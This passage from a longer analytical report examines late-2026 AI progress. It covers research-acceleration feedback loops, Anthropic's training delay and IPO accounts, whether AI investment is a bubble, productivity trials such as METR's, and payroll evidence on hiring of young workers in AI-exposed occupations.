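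The two statements are hard to reconcile. Google released four models in seven weeks, so things may have changed that quickly. But the first statement was a measurement and the second was an executive's remark in an interview, so the remark shouldn't outweigh the earlier finding until Google publishes new data.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Doubling the overall pace of AI progress requires a much larger speedup in algorithmic research. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, and the growth rates above illustrate the reasoning. If effective compute normally grows 11.25-fold a year, doubling the pace means achieving two years' growth, or 127-fold, in one year. Chips and spending still supply their usual 3.75-fold, so algorithms must supply the other 34-fold, which would have taken 3.2 years at the old rate of threefold a year.

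Algorithmic progress depends on experiments as well as researchers. If the two matter equally, progress rises only with the square root of research labor, so 3.2 times the progress needs about ten times the labor. Cotra estimates the required increase in labor at four to nine times at the start and about ten times by now, because the easy ideas are found first. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

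Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company whose researchers suddenly have far more ideas to test would also buy far more compute for testing them. METR ruled out training compute as the cause, which is a different thing from compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula of Greenblatt's, in which progress in software is proportional to

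labor^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

For software progress to triple, labor would have to rise 7.4-fold if experiment compute stayed fixed, but only threefold if compute also tripled. Tripling labor alone would raise progress 1.8-fold, which is less than half of the gain. Tadepalli likewise puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. The objection seems sound to the extent that Anthropic did expand its experiments, which is likely because its total spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year.

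Whether such a loop keeps accelerating depends on how many times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles, a number usually called *r*. Suppose AI does all the research, and its output grows in step with its efficiency. If *r* is 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes about 11% less time than the one before, so progress keeps speeding up. If *r* is 0.8, each doubling takes about 19% longer, and progress slows down. In 2025, Tom Davidson, a researcher at the nonprofit Forethought who has done much of the work on this question, gave a central guess of about 1.2, with wide uncertainty.

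Tadepalli's objection changes the answer. If *r* is 1.2 when labor and experiments grow together, but the company can't get more chips, only labor grows. With a labor exponent of 0.55, each doubling then takes about 22% longer than the last. Progress would keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips only if *r* were above 1.8.

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, adds two feedback loops to the software loop. In the second, AI designs better chips, and in the third, AI and robots build more chip factories and power plants. Each loop could sustain progress when the one before it ran short of improvements, but each is slower than the last. New software can be running within days, a new chip design has to be made in existing factories, and a new factory takes years to build. If the software loop stalled in 2028 for lack of chips, the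 other two would be unlikely to restart progress that same year, so progress could plateau for several years even if all three loops eventually worked.

### Slowing down on purpose

A company can also choose to use fewer resources than it has. In his November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

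The six-week training delay probably has a tiny effect on the overall pace. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (AI Futures Project, December 2026) models the delay and estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5–7% of the six weeks. Anthropic continues smaller-scale research in the meantime, so the January run can start with better methods, and competitors have not stopped training. To have a real effect, a delay would have to cover most of the leading developers, and research as well as large training runs. Tadepalli draws the same lesson for regulation and favors limits on the compute that companies use for research.

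The announcement matters to employers mainly because Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Until then, its customers have to automate with the models they already have, so they would see something much like a plateau even as the company's unreleased models get better.

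## Market and company accounts: whether AI investment is a bubble

Developers can keep buying more chips and power only while somebody pays for them. Reported estimates put the largest technology companies' capital expenditure for 2026 at $720 billion to $740 billion, much of it for AI data centers. Whether this is a bubble depends on profits years from now, so nobody can know yet. But analysts can estimate how much customers would have to spend on AI to justify the investment, and compare that with Anthropic's accounts, which have been public since October.

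### How much customers would have to spend

If the whole $740 billion is spent on AI and the equipment is worthless after five years, the owners write off $148 billion a year. If half of what customers pay then goes on electricity, staff and other running costs, customers would have to spend $296 billion a year on AI for the owners to get their money back.

The table shows how that figure changes with the lifetime of the equipment and with the margin.

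| Equipment lifetime | Yearly write-off | Revenue needed at 40% margin | At 50% | At 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $247 billion | $617 billion | $493 billion | $411 billion |
| 4 years | $185 billion | $463 billion | $370 billion | $308 billion |
| 5 years | $148 billion | $370 billion | $296 billion | $247 billion |
| 6 years | $123 billion | $308 billion | $247 billion | $206 billion |

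Most AI chips still work after three years, but customers may not pay much to use them once newer chips do the same work with less electricity. Large technology companies have generally written off servers over five or six years, while the investor Michael Burry argued in 2025 that two or three would be more realistic.

Chips and other equipment make up about 80% of the cost of a data center, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). If the other 20% pays for buildings and power connections that last 20 years, the revenue needed falls from $296 billion to about $252 billion with five-year chips, and from $493 billion to about $409 billion with three-year chips. But investors also want a profit. If they earned 10% a year on whatever part of the $740 billion they had not yet recovered, the original five-year figure would rise from $296 billion to about $390 billion.

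The example also covers only one year's spending. If companies spent $740 billion every year, the annual write-offs would grow until they reached $740 billion after five years. Customers would then have to spend $1.48 trillion a year. Chips that lasted three years instead of five would lead to the same total two years sooner. US employers pay very roughly $13 trillion a year in wages and salaries, and $1.48 trillion is about 11% of that. Developers sell AI worldwide, and customers buy it not only to save labor, but investment can't stay at this level for long unless AI does a great deal of valuable work.

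Current revenue is well short of even the smaller figure. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion. OpenAI's was about $5.7 billion in the first quarter, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a market commentary that cites The Information. At those rates the two companies would take in about $90 billion a year, less than a third of $296 billion. That estimate leaves out OpenAI's growth since March, the AI sales of Google and Microsoft, and whatever Meta gains from better-targeted advertising. But adding what Amazon and Google earn by renting computers to Anthropic would count the same customer spending twice.

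### Anthropic's revenue and its $80.7 billion loss

On October 26, Anthropic filed its registration statement, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public (Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026)). Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that the company's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 13.5 times as much as a year earlier, and its net loss was $80.7 billion.

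Of that loss, $72.4 billion came from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose a lender holds a $1 billion note, and the shares it converts into are now worth $3 billion. The company owes the lender $2 billion more, which accounting rules treat as a loss even though no cash has left the company. Anthropic's loss was therefore so large because its own value had risen sharply. Another $8.8 billion came from a similar revaluation of agreements to sell such notes, according to Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”*.

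These paper losses have a real cost for other shareholders, who end up owning a smaller part of the company. But they don't show whether customers pay enough to cover the cost of serving them. The operating loss, which is a better guide to that, was $693 million, down from $2.1 billion a year earlier. Anthropic prefers an adjusted figure, a profit of $1.6 billion, which leaves out share-based pay and some charitable donations. The operating loss is the fairer measure, since staff would presumably want more cash if they got no shares.

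In the first quarter of 2025, Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue. In the second quarter of 2026, it spent 48 cents and made an operating profit of $974 million, its first in the six quarters the filing covers. The lower figure suggests that the 50% margin in the worked example is slightly generous. Anthropic's suppliers have to cover electricity, staff and their own profits out of those 48 cents, so less than 48 cents of each dollar can pay for hardware.

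Anthropic's revenue growth then slowed to 45% in the third quarter, after revenue had more than doubled in the second, and the adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 11%. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes this mainly to competition, because users disliked several of Anthropic's models while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. If so, the slowdown is bad news for Anthropic's shareholders but not a sign of weak demand for AI. Growth of 45% a quarter would still multiply revenue by 4.4 in a year.

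### Fixed bills and customers who can leave

Anthropic owns very little of the hardware it uses. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year, but by June 30 it had signed leases worth $321.4 billion that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Other companies own the data centers and can borrow to build them because Anthropic has promised to pay.

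Estimates of Anthropic's total commitments depend on which contracts they include. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gives the lowest. Tully counts $630 billion in seven contracts and says that Anthropic can't cancel 70% of it, or $441 billion. Parekh and Mowshowitz both arrive at about $800 billion. According to an amended filing in November, Anthropic must pay at least about $121 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $45 billion to Microsoft, even if their computers stand idle. The money is due only as the companies deliver the capacity, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, so construction delays would also delay the payments.

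Anthropic's customers have made no comparable promise. Kahn (2026) stresses in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that they can leave at any time. The five largest customers provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

A rough calculation suggests that Anthropic could survive a brief pause in revenue growth, but that a long one would be dangerous. At the third quarter's rate, revenue is about $67 billion a year. Costs other than compute were about $5 billion in the second quarter, or $20 billion a year. If the $441 billion falls due evenly over five years, compute costs $88 billion a year, and the company loses about $41 billion a year. It had about $130 billion in cash and short-term investments in June and raised at most $81 billion more in November, so it could last about five years. If the whole $800 billion fell due over the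 same period, it would lose about $113 billion a year and run out of money in less than two years.

OpenAI is in a weaker position than Anthropic. Its 2025 accounts, which leaked to the press, show revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. By Augment's figures, it was still spending about $2.22 for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2026. That is close to Anthropic's ratio a year earlier, so OpenAI could still become profitable, but it depends far more than Anthropic on investors' willingness to keep funding its losses.

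### What Anthropic's share price assumes

On November 18 Anthropic sold shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026) calls it the largest IPO by initial proceeds, ahead of the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June. SpaceX's total later reached $85.7 billion, after its banks sold extra shares. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the price was above Anthropic's proposed range, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the shares rose on their first day of trading. But the valuation of about $1.5 trillion was below the $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion that Tully had reported as expected three weeks earlier. Investors were therefore eager to buy only at a lower price than Anthropic's backers had hoped for.

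A valuation of $1.5 trillion is about 22 times Anthropic's current yearly revenue. The argument for paying that much depends on AI being able to do white-collar work. In August, the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic was likely to tell investors its potential market was worth more than $30 trillion a year. That estimate is based on the human labor AI models could do rather than on what companies spend on software. *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more* (Dina, 2026) compares it with the $2.4 trillion in revenue that 191 listed US technology companies earned in the previous year.

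Such a figure measures the size of a market rather than forecasting sales, and it assumes that customers would pay as much for AI as they now pay people. They will pay less, because an employer has little reason to replace a $60,000 clerk with a $60,000 agent. If competition cut the price of the agent's work to a tenth of the wage, the $30 trillion market would shrink to $3 trillion even if AI did every task in it.

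Anthropic would need only a small part of that market to justify its share price, though. PitchBook (2026), a research company that covers private markets, estimated in June that an earlier valuation of $965 billion required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 and gross margins of 40–50%. Scaling that revenue in proportion to a $1.5 trillion valuation gives about $540 billion to $700 billion, or around 2% of $30 trillion. To reach that from $67 billion, Anthropic would have to grow by 70–80% a year for four years, much more slowly than it is growing now. The share price could therefore be justified without AI replacing most office workers, but AI would have to become one of companies' largest costs.

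Whether Anthropic's shares prove a good investment depends heavily on next year's revenue. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculates the returns for a buyer who pays $2 trillion for the company, assuming that after next year it grows as fast as Alphabet, Google's parent, did in its best decade. If next year's revenue is only $82 billion, in line with the third-quarter slowdown, the buyer earns 2.2–4.5% a year, less than a US government bond pays. If it is $193 billion, the buyer earns 11.4–13.9% a year. At the actual price of $1.5 trillion, each return would be about three percentage points higher. Even then, the pessimistic case would barely beat a government bond, and it assumes a decade of growth that very few companies have achieved.

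A figure in Anthropic's IPO filing suggests that AI has replaced few office staff so far. Companies pay an average of less than $75 a month for each Claude user who doesn't write code, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). That is less than $900 a year, or under 2% of a $50,000 salary, which looks like the price of a tool that helps staff rather than replaces them. The average can hide a few heavy users, and an agent that works without supervision may not count as a user. But if investors expect AI companies to capture money now spent on the wages of accountants and administrators, most of that revenue has yet to arrive.

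### The case for a bubble

Part of the industry's revenue comes from its own investments. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales, the developer reports a funding round, and the share prices of both may rise, though no outside customer has paid anything. The deal is sound if the developer later finds enough customers, but otherwise the chipmaker loses both its investment and its future sales to the developer.

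Many real deals are circular in this way, though more complicated. Minevich (2026), in *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous*, notes that Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion in lease payments for a data center campus in Ohio built for OpenAI, its own customer. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, which has promised them a total of more than $230 billion. Microsoft, which has a stake in OpenAI, received close to half of what OpenAI spent in 2025, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors). Circular deals can't explain all the demand, since most of Anthropic's 11,900 customers that pay more than $100,000 a year are not its investors, but they do mean that one large failure could spread quickly.

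Debt adds to the risk, because lenders can force a company into bankruptcy while shareholders can only sell. Morgan Stanley expects companies to issue nearly $570 billion of AI-related debt in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reports that even Google, one of the world's most profitable companies, announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion. Some borrowers have also made much longer commitments than their customers have. Oracle disclosed $248 billion in data center leases that run for 15 to 19 years, while its customers' contracts often run for five, according to a June 2026 *Fortune* article.

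The clearest warning comes from CoreWeave, a specialist cloud company that rents out AI chips. In October the yield on its bonds due in 2031 passed 16%, a level at which lenders seriously doubt they will be repaid. Minevich cites a Reuters estimate of a nearly 63% chance that CoreWeave will default within five years, even though Nvidia has agreed to buy its unsold capacity until 2032. Shares in specialist cloud companies and Chinese AI companies have also fallen.

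Other market falls are harder to interpret. Nvidia lost nearly $2 trillion in value, more than 30%, in the six weeks after its record high on October 6. But its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on November 12, and Congress has called him to testify, so the fall doesn't reflect only investors' views of demand for AI. Taiwan's main share index, which chipmakers dominate, fell by a record number of points in November over uncertainty about US data center policy after the midterm elections, according to The Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026). That may not be a record in percentage terms, because the same percentage fall equals more points when the index is higher.

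Minevich also points to a decline in funding for AI companies, from $239.1 billion in the first quarter to $153.1 billion in the second and $103.3 billion in the third. But a few enormous deals make these totals too erratic to establish a downward trend. Anthropic alone raised $65 billion in late May. If the second-quarter total includes that round, all other companies raised about $88 billion, less than the third-quarter total.

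A more basic worry is that customers may not gain anything from AI. Apollo, a large asset manager, found no payoff from it outside the technology industry. Yet most of the money needed to justify investing $740 billion a year has to come from companies outside that industry, such as banks, insurers and retailers. They will not keep increasing their spending for years without some return.

Still, Apollo's finding is what one would expect at this stage even if AI is useful. If customers spend about $90 billion a year on AI and get twice that in value, their net gain is $90 billion, or about 0.3% of US economic output. That would be hard to detect among changes in interest rates, tariffs and wages. Competition may also force companies to pass the gains on to consumers as lower prices, in which case the gains would never appear in profits. The finding would be much stronger evidence against AI's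 usefulness if it still held when AI spending was five times as high.

### The case against

The simplest argument against a bubble is that customers want more AI than developers can supply. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies laid far more fiber-optic cable than anyone needed, and most of it carried no traffic when the market crashed. Today's AI chips, by contrast, are in use, and the shortages described in the previous section suggest that developers could sell more if they had more capacity.

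However, demand at today's prices is only reassuring if those prices cover costs. Anthropic's did by the second quarter of 2026, while OpenAI was still selling at a heavy loss in the first quarter. Many customers are also experimenting, and Axios reported in June that some companies were rethinking their AI spending. Nolan notes Anthropic's estimate that 5–7% of its revenue this year came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies, so it can't count on keeping that revenue.

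Revenue growth is better evidence, because most customers don't keep buying more of a product that disappoints them. The number of companies paying Anthropic more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 in September 2025 to 11,900. In the worked example, breaking even with five-year chips required $296 billion in revenue a year, a little over three times the current revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI combined. If their combined revenue grew at half of Anthropic's third-quarter rate, it would pass $296 billion in about a year and a half.

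Cheaper tokens don't automatically make old chips worthless, because better software lets the same chip do more. Competition from models with downloadable weights is cutting the price of inference by an estimated 30–50% a year, according to Fortune. If a chip always produced the same number of tokens, its yearly income would fall by the same percentage. But the growth figures in the previous section imply that each unit of hardware could do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. By this rough estimate, its income would change by between −12% and +24% a year, depending on how fast prices fell.

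AI investment looks riskier for some companies than for others. Companies that borrowed heavily to buy chips and rent them out, such as CoreWeave, already show signs of distress. The largest technology companies can pay for most of their construction with profits from other businesses, and Anthropic sells its service for more than it costs to run. Lenders, builders and weaker developers are therefore the most likely to fail. Those failures could be severe, but they would not necessarily mean that AI as a whole was a bad investment.

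### Why a bubble isn't a ceiling

A bubble in AI investment would not by itself show that the technology has reached its limits, since investors can overpay for a technology that keeps improving or profit from one that has stopped. Still, people who predict a plateau often treat financial excess as evidence for it. *The End of AI Exponentiation* (Kebande, 2026), for example, lists speculative investment, data shortages and weak reasoning as signs that exponential progress is ending.

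| | Models keep improving | Models reach a technical ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| **Investment pays off** | Revenue pays for ever larger models, and AI takes over more office work each year | Developers cut training costs and earn steady profits from today's models, which firms gradually learn to use |
| **Investment loses money** | Competition or overbuilding wipes out profits, but customers get better AI at lower prices | Funding collapses and progress stops, though firms keep using the existing models |

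The capability measurements described earlier put late 2026 in the left-hand column. The accounts can't yet show which row it belongs in.

The rows and columns are linked, however, because a ceiling on progress would make a crash more likely. If the best models stopped improving, cheap rivals would catch up within months, and no developer could charge much more than its running costs. A ceiling without a crash (the top right-hand box) is possible mainly because developers could stop paying for training. That outcome would suit companies with loyal customers and few fixed bills, so Anthropic's commitments would put it at a disadvantage.

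Investors can lose money on a technology that still succeeds, as happened with British railways in the 1840s. Investors rushed to fund new lines, and Parliament approved thousands of miles of them. Railway shares then lost roughly two-thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850. Yet over about the same period the network grew from around 2,000 miles to more than 6,000, and it transformed the British economy. Something similar happened with the fiber-optic companies of the late 1990s. Global Crossing and WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002, but their cables later carried online video and other services at a fraction of the original cost.

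The comparison with AI is imperfect because railways and cables last for decades, while most of the chips bought in 2026 will be obsolete by the early 2030s. An internet company could still use 1999 cable in 2010. If AI investment crashed and took ten years to recover, the main physical assets left would be buildings and power connections, which account for about a fifth of what the data centers cost. The trained models would also remain, since they don't wear out.

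### How a crash would slow progress and lower prices

A crash would slow AI progress mainly by cutting training. For example, a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue might spend $5 billion on serving customers, $3 billion on staff and other costs, and $7 billion on training and research computing, with investors covering the $5 billion loss. If investors stopped, the developer couldn't spend less on serving customers without losing some of them. If it also kept staff and other costs the same, it would have to cut training and research computing from $7 billion to $2 billion. For months, the only change its customers noticed might be a delay in the next model.

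At the growth rates in the previous section, better chips and better algorithms normally multiply effective compute by about 4.5 each year, and rising spending brings the total to about 11. If spending fell by five-sevenths, as in the example, effective compute would grow only about 1.3-fold that year, or about a tenth of a normal year's progress. A developer that halved its spending would still make about a third of a normal year's progress. Both rough estimates assume that algorithms keep improving as fast as before, which is optimistic when researchers have fewer chips for experiments.

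The slowdown for the industry as a whole would probably be smaller. The chips would survive a crash, and companies with cash could buy them cheaply from bankrupt owners. Google could keep funding research from its advertising profits, and Anthropic has a large reserve. Developers would also be reluctant to cut training while their rivals kept going. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that the company will lose to competitors unless AI helps it build better AI. The greater damage would come two or three years after the crash, when a recovery might otherwise have begun, because chipmakers would have cancelled new factories and computing power would be short.

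Employers would still have the existing models. The cost of training them is already in the past, and a buyer of a bankrupt developer would have every reason to keep selling access to them. Running them could also become much cheaper. Take the data center in New Carlisle, which cost about $35 billion and draws 1.1 gigawatts. Written off over five years, it costs $7 billion a year, while electricity at $70 per megawatt-hour costs only about $0.7 billion. If a new owner bought the site for a fifth of its original cost and used it for five years, the total would fall from $7.7 billion a year to about $2.1 billion, or by nearly three-quarters. (This leaves out staff and repairs.)

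Competition would pass much of that saving on to customers. A crash could therefore delay the models that might do an accountant's whole job, while making today's models cheap enough to do more of the accountant's tasks. Employers who had found agents slightly too expensive might then find them much cheaper than staff.

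## Workplace trials and employment records

If a crash made today's models cheap, the effect on jobs would depend on how much those models speed up work and on what employers do with the time saved. Researchers study the speedup with workplace trials, which compare people or tasks with and without AI. They look for employers' responses in payrolls, household surveys and job postings.

### Trials with individual workers

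The best-known early study covers 5,172 customer-support agents at a large software company, which introduced an AI assistant in stages from late 2020. The assistant read each chat and suggested replies that the agent could use or ignore. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond compared agents who had the assistant with agents still waiting for it. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. The gain was about 30% for less skilled and less experienced agents, while the best agents gained little speed and did slightly worse work. The company chose who got the assistant first, so this was not a randomized trial.

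In a randomized trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they were allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The 16 programmers listed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The AI tools in the trial are now outdated, but the programmers' mistake is still a reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

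Other trials with programmers found gains. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of AI statistics, reports typical gains of 26% in software development and 50% in marketing output, with smaller gains in tasks that need deeper reasoning. The 26% matches the result of experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company, where researchers counted finished code changes instead of hours. METR's programmers also had years of experience with their own projects, so they had less to learn from AI, and it had more chances to make mistakes.

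METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten programmers who had also been in the first trial (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the 47 new recruits (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no change, but METR thinks both results probably understate the benefit of AI, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without it. Some refused to take part, and 30–50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One reported avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

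The trial can miss a large effect if programmers keep out the tasks that AI speeds up. Suppose AI halves the time on three of every ten equally long tasks and makes no difference to the others. It then saves 15% of the time overall, but if programmers keep all the tasks it speeds up out of the trial, the measured saving is zero. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put off more people. Programmers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

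METR avoided most of these problems in a pilot published on November 30, 2026. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script (a program that gives a model further training) run faster. METR randomly assigned each of them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

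| Trial | Participants | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support, from 2020 | 5,172 agents | With and without an AI assistant | 15% more issues resolved per hour |
| METR, early 2025 | 16 programmers, 246 tasks | AI allowed or forbidden | Tasks took 19% longer |
| METR, from August 2025 | 57 programmers, 800+ tasks | AI allowed or forbidden | 18% less time (returning) or 4% less (new) |
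| METR, November 2026 | People optimizing one script | Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 | Same result in 4.4 hours instead of 8 |

Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 and Fable 5 was in use by July, so the speed-up comes from less than half a year of progress. That is hard to reconcile with a plateau in models' usefulness. However, AI is strongest at work that a computer can measure exactly, such as reducing a script's running time. The figure may also exaggerate the difference in results. If people with Opus 4.6 made little progress after the fifth hour, a slightly faster script from the Fable 5 group would look like a large saving of time.

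### From faster work to fewer jobs

Faster work isn't always worth more to an employer. In a May survey on AI use, METR (2026) asked separately about the speed of work and its value to the worker's team or managers. An analyst who can make a chart in a tenth of the time may make ten times as many charts, most of which nobody would have asked for before.

Most jobs also include work that AI speeds up less. In July, METR (2026) considered what it means for a researcher's output that Anthropic's staff merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. The note uses a standard formula from economics:

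U = [b × g^(σ−1) + (1 − b)]^(1/(σ−1))

*U* is the factor by which the researcher's total output rises, *b* is the share of working time spent coding before AI, and *g* is the factor by which AI speeds up coding. σ describes how easily extra code can make up for a lack of other work, such as deciding which experiment to run. METR tried a range of values for σ because nobody knows the right one. When σ is close to 1, the formula simplifies to U = g^b. In that case, a researcher who used to spend a third of the day coding and now codes eight times as fast is twice as productive.

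Even a doubling of productivity doesn't determine how many people a firm will employ. With the 15% gain from the customer-support study, a firm could answer the same number of customers with 13% fewer agents. If a fifth of its agents leave every year, it could make that cut in about eight months by not replacing them. But it could also keep everyone and answer customers faster, or win business from a competitor, which might then need fewer agents. A trial inside one firm doesn't measure any of these effects. It also includes only employees, so it misses the applicants the firm would have hired without AI.

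Trials can be misleading about hiring. In the customer-support result, AI helped beginners most, which could lead firms to hire more of them, because a beginner with AI comes closer to an expert at a lower wage. But AI helps beginners most when it can already do much of their work, so a firm might instead decide that it doesn't need them. Only employment records can settle which of these happens.

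### Young workers in payroll records

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, the most influential employment study, uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for companies with more than 26 million US workers. The latest version (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. It ranks occupations by how much of the work a language model could help with, divides them into five groups, and compares employment by age within each group.

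The employment records show no general loss of jobs. Employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). There is no comparable gap among experienced workers. Nearly half of the 19% gap comes from growth in less exposed occupations, so it does not mean that one in five jobs was lost.

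The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving or losing their jobs. It is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment is flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use it to help with their own work. Base pay has hardly changed.

The earlier headline figures instead compared exposed and less exposed young workers at the same firm in the same month, to control for shocks to individual firms. The first version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) reported a 13% relative decline in August 2025, and the November version raised it to 16%. Suppose a firm has 100 young workers of each kind. If it loses a big customer and cuts both groups to 90, the relative decline is zero. If it cuts the exposed group to 80 and the other to 95, the relative decline is about 16%.

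The new 19% has no such control. Measured the same way, the gap was already 15% in July 2025, so it widened by four percentage points in eleven months, not six. The researchers say they changed the headline because the simpler comparison requires no modeling choices. But *No Widespread Displacement*, their own summary of the revision (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), also reports that after improvements to the data, the firm-level estimates point the same way but depend more on how the model is specified. That weakens one of the study's original strengths, because readers can be less confident that the gap exists within firms and not only between them.

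### Other explanations for the gap

Economists have trouble isolating ChatGPT's effect on the hiring of young office workers because its release came at about the same time as several other changes that could reduce hiring.

Interest rates are the most obvious alternative explanation for the gap. The US Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, and higher rates discourage firms from hiring people who will take years to become profitable. But rates peaked in mid-2023 and started to fall in September 2024, while the gap kept widening until at least June 2026. The gap also persists when Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for how sensitive each occupation is to rate increases.

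Technology companies hired far too many people during the pandemic and then stopped, which could explain a fall in junior programmers but not the whole gap, because the gap remains when the researchers leave out technology firms and computer occupations. A correction for over-hiring should also have ended once employment returned to normal. Exposed young workers were back at roughly their pre-pandemic relative position by November 2022, and they have since fallen below it.

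A change in US tax law affected some of the same jobs. From 2022, companies had to deduct software development costs over five years instead of all at once. Under the old rule, a startup that spent its entire $1 million revenue on programmers would have had no taxable profit. Under the new one, it could deduct only a tenth of that cost in the first year, so it would have owed 21% tax on $900,000 that it had already paid out in wages. This gave companies a strong reason not to hire programmers, but it has little to do with customer service or accounting. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic work in July 2025, and the gap has grown since.

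Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Occupations exposed to AI employ more graduates, so a general slump in demand for graduates would look like an effect of AI. Accounting for education shrinks the gap, but it may also remove part of AI's real effect, because AI is good at the sort of written, standardized knowledge that universities teach. Statistical controls cannot separate the effect of AI from that of a slump in graduate hiring.

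Employment in exposed and less exposed occupations was already diverging at times before ChatGPT, which is another reason for caution. The ADP sample contains mostly larger firms, and only firms that survived throughout. Its gap is bigger than the one in national surveys, so the true national figure is probably below 19%. Still, if the cause were interest rates, over-hiring or taxes, the three most popular alternative explanations, the gap should have stopped growing by now. AI probably accounts for some of the decline, though nobody has shown how much.

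The *AI Index* reports a starker figure, a fall of nearly 20% since 2024 in employment of software developers aged 22 to 25. The 2025 version of the payroll study reported a fall of almost the same size since late 2022. The two may rest on the same records, so counting them as separate evidence would be unwise. The rival explanations also all fit programming better than any other occupation.

### Unemployment, hiring and pay elsewhere

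Official unemployment data show the same trend as the payroll data, though less strongly. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), a November study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, finds that unemployment has risen more since late 2022 in occupations exposed to AI, especially among young workers. Workers in these occupations are taking longer to find new jobs, but they aren't losing jobs any faster.

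Unemployment can rise without any increase in dismissals if the unemployed take longer to find jobs. If 1% of workers lose their jobs each month and 25% of the unemployed find one, unemployment settles at 1/(1 + 25), or 3.8%. If only 20% find one, it settles at 4.8%. Kaymak's result, which comes from different data, thus matches the payroll study's finding that the change is in hiring.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined the government's household survey for June to August 2026, when a new class of graduates was looking for work and AI was in wide use. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, and did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. Including those who wanted a job but had stopped looking made the rate nearly two percentage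 points higher, but this broader rate did not rise significantly either.

These findings conflict less than they appear to. A gap that has widened slowly since 2022 would not show up as a jump in one summer. A graduate who wanted to be a financial analyst but works in a restaurant counts as employed in Fairlie and Wu's study, while in the payroll study the same person lowers employment in the group that includes analysts and raises it in the group that includes restaurant workers. The results are consistent with AI making it harder for young people to get the office jobs they trained for, without yet leaving many more of them unemployed.

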